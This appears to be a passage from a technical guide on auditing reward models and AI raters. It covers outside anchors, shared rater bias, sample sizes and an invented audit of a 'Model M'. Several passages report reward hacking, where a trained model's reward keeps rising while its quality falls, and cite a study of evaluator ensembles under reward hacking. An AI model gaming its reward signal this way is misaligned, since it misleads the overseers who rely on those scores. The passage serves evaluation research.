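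## Checking against outside evidence and reaching a verdict

To find a bias that raters of every lineage share, the evaluator needs an *anchor*, a measure of quality from outside the raters under test, such as blind expert judgment or an exact check. Changing the raters can't expose such a bias. In Model M's completed audit, which uses invented figures, blind experts put M at +1.1 for helpfulness but only +0.3 for harmlessness. M is therefore a good assistant of roughly average harmlessness, even though it ranked at or near the top on both.

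### What makes an anchor useful

Write an anchor's result for helpfulness as A = Q₁ + η, where η is the anchor's own error. Subtracting it from the helpfulness score gives

S₁ − A = B + E₁ + N₁ − η

If η is unrelated to the rater's errors, it makes this difference less certain but doesn't bias it. If the anchor shares a bias with the rater, the shared part cancels and the evaluator can't detect it. Suppose M's score includes 0.7 of undeserved credit for polish. Comparing it with scores from experts who ignore polish would reveal all 0.7 on average. Using experts who overrate polish by 0.3 would reveal only 0.4, and using a model judge that overrates it as much as the rater does would reveal nothing.

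A noisy anchor can therefore be more useful than a precise one that shares the rater's tastes, since more judgments reduce only the noise.

| Anchor | For helpfulness | For harmlessness | How its errors could match the raters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | Maths answers, working code, precise instructions | Very few cases, such as whether a response repeats a secret | Seldom, but it covers only part of the attribute |
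| Blind experts | Can check facts and reasoning | Can judge whether dangerous advice would work | They may also like polish |
| Crowd votes | Many votes on real requests | Voters may not recognise a subtle danger | Voters may like length and formatting |
| Held-out model judge | Cheap for any request | Cheap for any request | It may share training data or a base model with the raters |

Exact checks for harmlessness are scarce, as the design of *RewardBench 2*, a test for reward models, shows (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). For instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", a short program checks which responses comply. For safety, the researchers relied on written rubrics, GPT-4o's judgments and a manual check of every example, and tried to avoid cases where users might disagree about what a model should do.

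Crowd votes are plentiful, but voters may favor longer answers. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just picks the longer response. On hard prompts it matched 59.8% of people's votes, slightly more than several real reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. When one of two answers was verifiably correct, it picked that answer only 46% of the time, and 31% for programming problems. Voters may like length for its own sake, although a longer answer to a hard question is sometimes better.

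How well a held-out model judge agrees with people depends on the judge and the subject. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs for which people had chosen a winner. The better one agreed with people 88% of the time in maths and 72% to 74% elsewhere. The other agreed 71% of the time in maths and 57% to 66% elsewhere. Even high agreement doesn't show that a judge's errors are unrelated to those of M's raters.

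Model judges and people can also differ in how readily they call a tie. In a small blind comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of four model judges preferred a newly trained model to its starting version in 63.3% of cases and preferred the starting version in 13.3%. For the majority of human annotators, who weren't experts, the figures were 50.7% and 8.7%. With ties excluded, the results were similar, and the trained model won 83% of the judges' decisions and 85% of the people's. An evaluator should report ties separately, since a win rate alone would have suggested that the judges and people disagreed about which model was better.

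Blinding hides from experts which model wrote a response, but not the response's style. They should therefore see versions matched for length and formatting. Different experts should judge helpfulness and harmlessness, to avoid a halo effect.

### Why a rater's benchmark accuracy is not enough

An evaluator might hope to avoid this work by using raters with high accuracy on a public benchmark. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether such measures predict what people think of a model trained with the rater, and named the resulting benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

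Nine reward models each scored 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model's preferences became training data for a separate copy of that language model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the copies without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The nine copies scored between 1172 and 1216. The original model scored 1178, and four of the reward models produced no visible improvement over it.

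The best predictor of these scores was how often a reward model matched human choices on a separate set of comparisons. The correlation was 0.77, but with only nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also tried dozens of combinations of measure and prompt category, so some high correlations could be due to chance. A reward model's results in its weakest category predicted the votes slightly better than its average did, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any category.

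A reward model's accuracy in ranking 20 existing language models had almost no correlation with the later votes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the models on hard prompts almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But it matched fewer of people's individual choices on those prompts than any other reward model listed, and the copy trained on its preferences scored only 1173. Averaging over many responses can hide errors that matter when training depends on individual comparisons.

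M's evaluator instead ranks finished models, and LMArena suggests that rank correlation may be the better measure for that task. So PPE doesn't show that good rankings are worthless, and its 0.77 doesn't measure how much to trust M's rank. PPE also provides little evidence about harmlessness, because Frick and colleagues removed potentially harmful conversations from their human-preference data.

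Newer work is less encouraging about accuracy as a predictor of training results. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two language models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The two were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks, including PPE. But when each supervised the training of the same smaller model, the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even though its reward kept rising.

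The two raters differed in how often they made the right choice for a bad reason, such as preferring a kind reply because it used bullet points. RRM-32B did so in 37% to 62% of its correct choices, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across the raters that Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated with results after training at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of choices that were right for a good reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

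Those high correlations should be read with caution because they come from a small group of related raters, and the outcomes are benchmark scores instead of human votes. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the raters' reasons matched them, so anything it tends to miss could affect both steps.

Which rater looks better can depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model supervised by a specially trained rater reached 803 points on a separate "gold" rating, then fell to 501. By that stage, a model supervised by an untrained rater had 542. Malik and colleagues found that results can also get much worse if the rater and the model being trained come from different lineages, so the highest-scoring rater isn't always the best choice.

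*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this difference between a rater's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting model the "proxy gap". Because of this gap, good benchmark results for the two raters are weak evidence about M's scores, so the evaluator needs anchor judgments of M's own responses.

### Why noise in one anchor looks like shared bias

A single anchor can make raters seem to share more bias than they do. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab prove this for raters that all judge the same quality. As before, rater j's score is rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ. The anchor is a = q + η, and its error η averages zero and is independent of the raters' errors. After removing the prompt offset bⱼ, the evaluator calculates rater j's apparent error as

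rⱼ − bⱼ − a = eⱼ − η

The same η is in every rater's apparent error. For any two raters j and k, then,

covariance of apparent errors = covariance of eⱼ and eₖ + variance of η

The terms that combine e with η vanish because the two are independent. Each rater's error variance also rises by the variance of η. A real bias with the same variance, shared by all the raters, would change every variance and covariance in the same way, so the evaluator can't distinguish it from η. Disagreement between raters doesn't help, because η cancels when one rater's score is subtracted from another's.

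A second anchor removes the problem if its error is independent of the first anchor's error and of the raters'. Call the anchors' errors η₁ and η₂, and measure rater j against one anchor and rater k against the other:

covariance of (eⱼ − η₁) and (eₖ − η₂) = covariance of eⱼ and eₖ

To find a single rater's error variance, the evaluator measures that rater against each anchor and takes the covariance of the two results. No noise term remains because η₁ and η₂ are unrelated.

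Afrin and Shihab checked the algebra in a simulation of four raters whose average had an error variance of 0.625. As the anchor's noise variance rose from 0 to 1, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.62 to 1.63, while the estimate from two anchors stayed at 0.62.

The method works only if the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the raters' errors. An error that the anchors share with each other but not with the raters still looks like rater bias. If polish raises both anchors' scores as much as it raises the raters' scores, its effect cancels out of every apparent error, and the evaluator finds no bias towards it.

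M's case already has two anchors, because helpfulness and harmlessness need separate judgments. Call them A₁ and A₂. Leaving sampling noise aside, the score equation gives

covariance of (S₁ − A₁) and (S₂ − A₂) = variance of B + covariance of η₁ and η₂

If the same experts judge both attributes, a halo effect can make their errors correlate. Suppose each anchor's error has a variance of 0.2 and the errors correlate at 0.5. The errors then add 0.1 to the covariance, so a true shared-bias variance of 0.13 would be estimated as 0.23. Using different experts for each attribute should remove most of this added covariance.

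### Two anchors in practice

In practice, anchors with independent errors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab used two reward models from different families, one built on Llama and the other on Mistral, to rank eight answers to each prompt. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K's maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that scored higher on one model tended to score lower on the other. An evaluator's verdict on such prompts would depend heavily on which anchor they used.

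The maths problems at least allowed an exact check. When the eight answers included a correct one, one anchor ranked a correct answer first 73% of the time and the other did so 66% of the time. The programming problems in HumanEval also have exact checks, but the small language model in this test solved none of the problems, so the checks couldn't separate better answers from worse ones.

Afrin and Shihab also developed a certificate, a statistical guarantee on how far the chosen answer's score could overstate its quality. They tested it on GSM8K using the answer key as one anchor and a reward model as the other. The evaluator estimates the raters' error variance from m pairs of answers, each pair to the same problem, and then adds a safety margin of

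4 × √(log(1/0.025) / 2m)

The 4 comes from the widest possible differences between the raters and each anchor. With 80 pairs, the margin is 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017. In all 855 combinations of settings, the margin was so large that the certificate guaranteed nothing beyond what the limits of the scoring scale already implied. Reducing the margin to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs. A small sample can still give a useful estimate of rater error, but not a guarantee of this kind.

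### How many blind comparisons to collect

In a blind comparison, an expert sees M's response and another model's response to the same prompt and picks the better one. The number needed depends on the smallest advantage that would matter. To distinguish a true win rate p from 50%, the evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

decisive votes. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If a 60% win rate is the smallest that matters,

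n = (0.98 + 0.41)² / 0.1² ≈ 194

Detecting a 60% win rate takes about 195 decisive votes, or about 280 comparisons if experts call three in ten a tie. Detecting a 55% win rate would take about 780 decisive votes, because halving the difference from 50% roughly quadruples the number needed. Each comparison should use a different prompt, since several votes on one prompt partly repeat the same information.

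Frick and colleagues collected about 190 votes for each pair of models. Their best and worst copies were 44 points apart, which is a win rate of about 56% on the usual Elo scale. Detecting that difference from votes on that pair alone would take about 490 votes. They got narrower margins of error by combining about 2,000 comparisons for each model.

### Model M's completed audit

All figures here are invented. Each row below the first keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that new raters or experts replace the previous ones.

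| Stage | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Fresh prompts | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Length and style matched across models | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Raters of another lineage | about +1.2 | about +1.2 |
| Blind experts | +1.1 | +0.3 |

For the last row, experts compared M with randomly chosen other models, using responses that the raters had also scored. Different experts judged each attribute, with 400 decisive comparisons per attribute. They preferred M's response 63% of the time for helpfulness and 54% for harmlessness. Suppose comparisons among the other models show that a model one standard deviation above average beats an average model 62% of the time. M's win rates then correspond to +1.1 standard deviations for helpfulness and +0.3 for harmlessness, each with a margin of about 0.4.

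The fall from +2.5 to +2.0 is about what the discount for luck predicted. The +2.0 still includes any rater bias and effects of optimisation.

Matching length and style lowers both scores by another 0.6. If the rewritten answers kept their content, the original raters were rewarding M's presentation on both attributes. This is the audit's best evidence of a shared bias, but it isn't proof, because M may deserve some of the credit for presentation, and the experts didn't compare its original answers with the plainer versions.

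The change from +1.4 to +1.2 is too small to interpret, since two raters could easily differ this much on one model. M's remaining lead suggests that its advantage isn't specific to the original lineage, though both lineages could share a mistake.

The experts' helpfulness score nearly matches that of the second pair of raters, but their harmlessness score is 0.9 lower, a larger gap than chance in the experts' votes would usually produce. A bias shared by the helpfulness and harmlessness raters should have raised both scores, so the gap suggests an error specific to harmlessness, such as giving too much credit for warnings. The experts may also have applied a different standard from the one the raters learned. The evaluator should read the cases where the experts and raters disagree before deciding which is right.

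The size of each drop in M's helpfulness score depends on the order of the tests, so the drops don't show that luck contributed 0.5, style 0.6, lineage 0.2 and other bias 0.1. Suppose the other lineage's raters reward M's style by 0.3, where the original raters reward it by 0.6. If the evaluator had changed the raters before matching style, M would have dropped from +2.0 to +1.5 and then to +1.2. The total is the same, but lineage would seem to account for 0.5 and style for only 0.3.

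The drops also reflect both bias and regression to the mean, because M attracted attention for its high scores from the original raters. Each row uses the standard deviation of its own measure as its unit, so a drop of 0.2 between two kinds of rater doesn't represent a fixed difference in quality.

The verdict rests mainly on the experts' judgments, because M was not selected based on them and the experts' errors are less likely to match the raters'. M ranks about 14th of the hundred models in helpfulness, well above average, with a plausible range from 7th to 24th. It ranks about 38th in harmlessness and could be slightly below average. Its high ranks on both measures therefore reflect genuine helpfulness, some luck, a presentation that both raters rewarded, and harmlessness scores that the experts' judgments don't support.

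### What to report when no good anchor exists

Sometimes the evaluator can't get independent evidence, most often for harmlessness. The result is then a statement about the raters' scores, such as "M ranks first on these two reward models", and not a claim that M is the most helpful and harmless model. The report should include:

- M's scores on fresh prompts, with their margins of error, and how many rankings people searched before noticing M
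- the lineage of each rater, and whether M's developers used these raters or their relatives
- the results of matching style and changing lineage, including any test that the evaluator couldn't run
- a range of estimates for M's quality under different assumptions about shared bias
- any exact checks, with a plain description of how little or how much of the attribute they cover

The earlier estimates for M range from +1.0 to +2.1 for helpfulness and from +0.6 to +1.7 for harmlessness. The experts' +0.3 for harmlessness is below that range, so the evaluator shouldn't present the bottom of the range as a worst case.

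An evaluator who has only a poor anchor can still use it, but should state which way it is likely to mislead. A judge trained on the same preference data as the raters will probably understate their bias. A few expert votes may be unbiased, but they will leave a wide margin of error.
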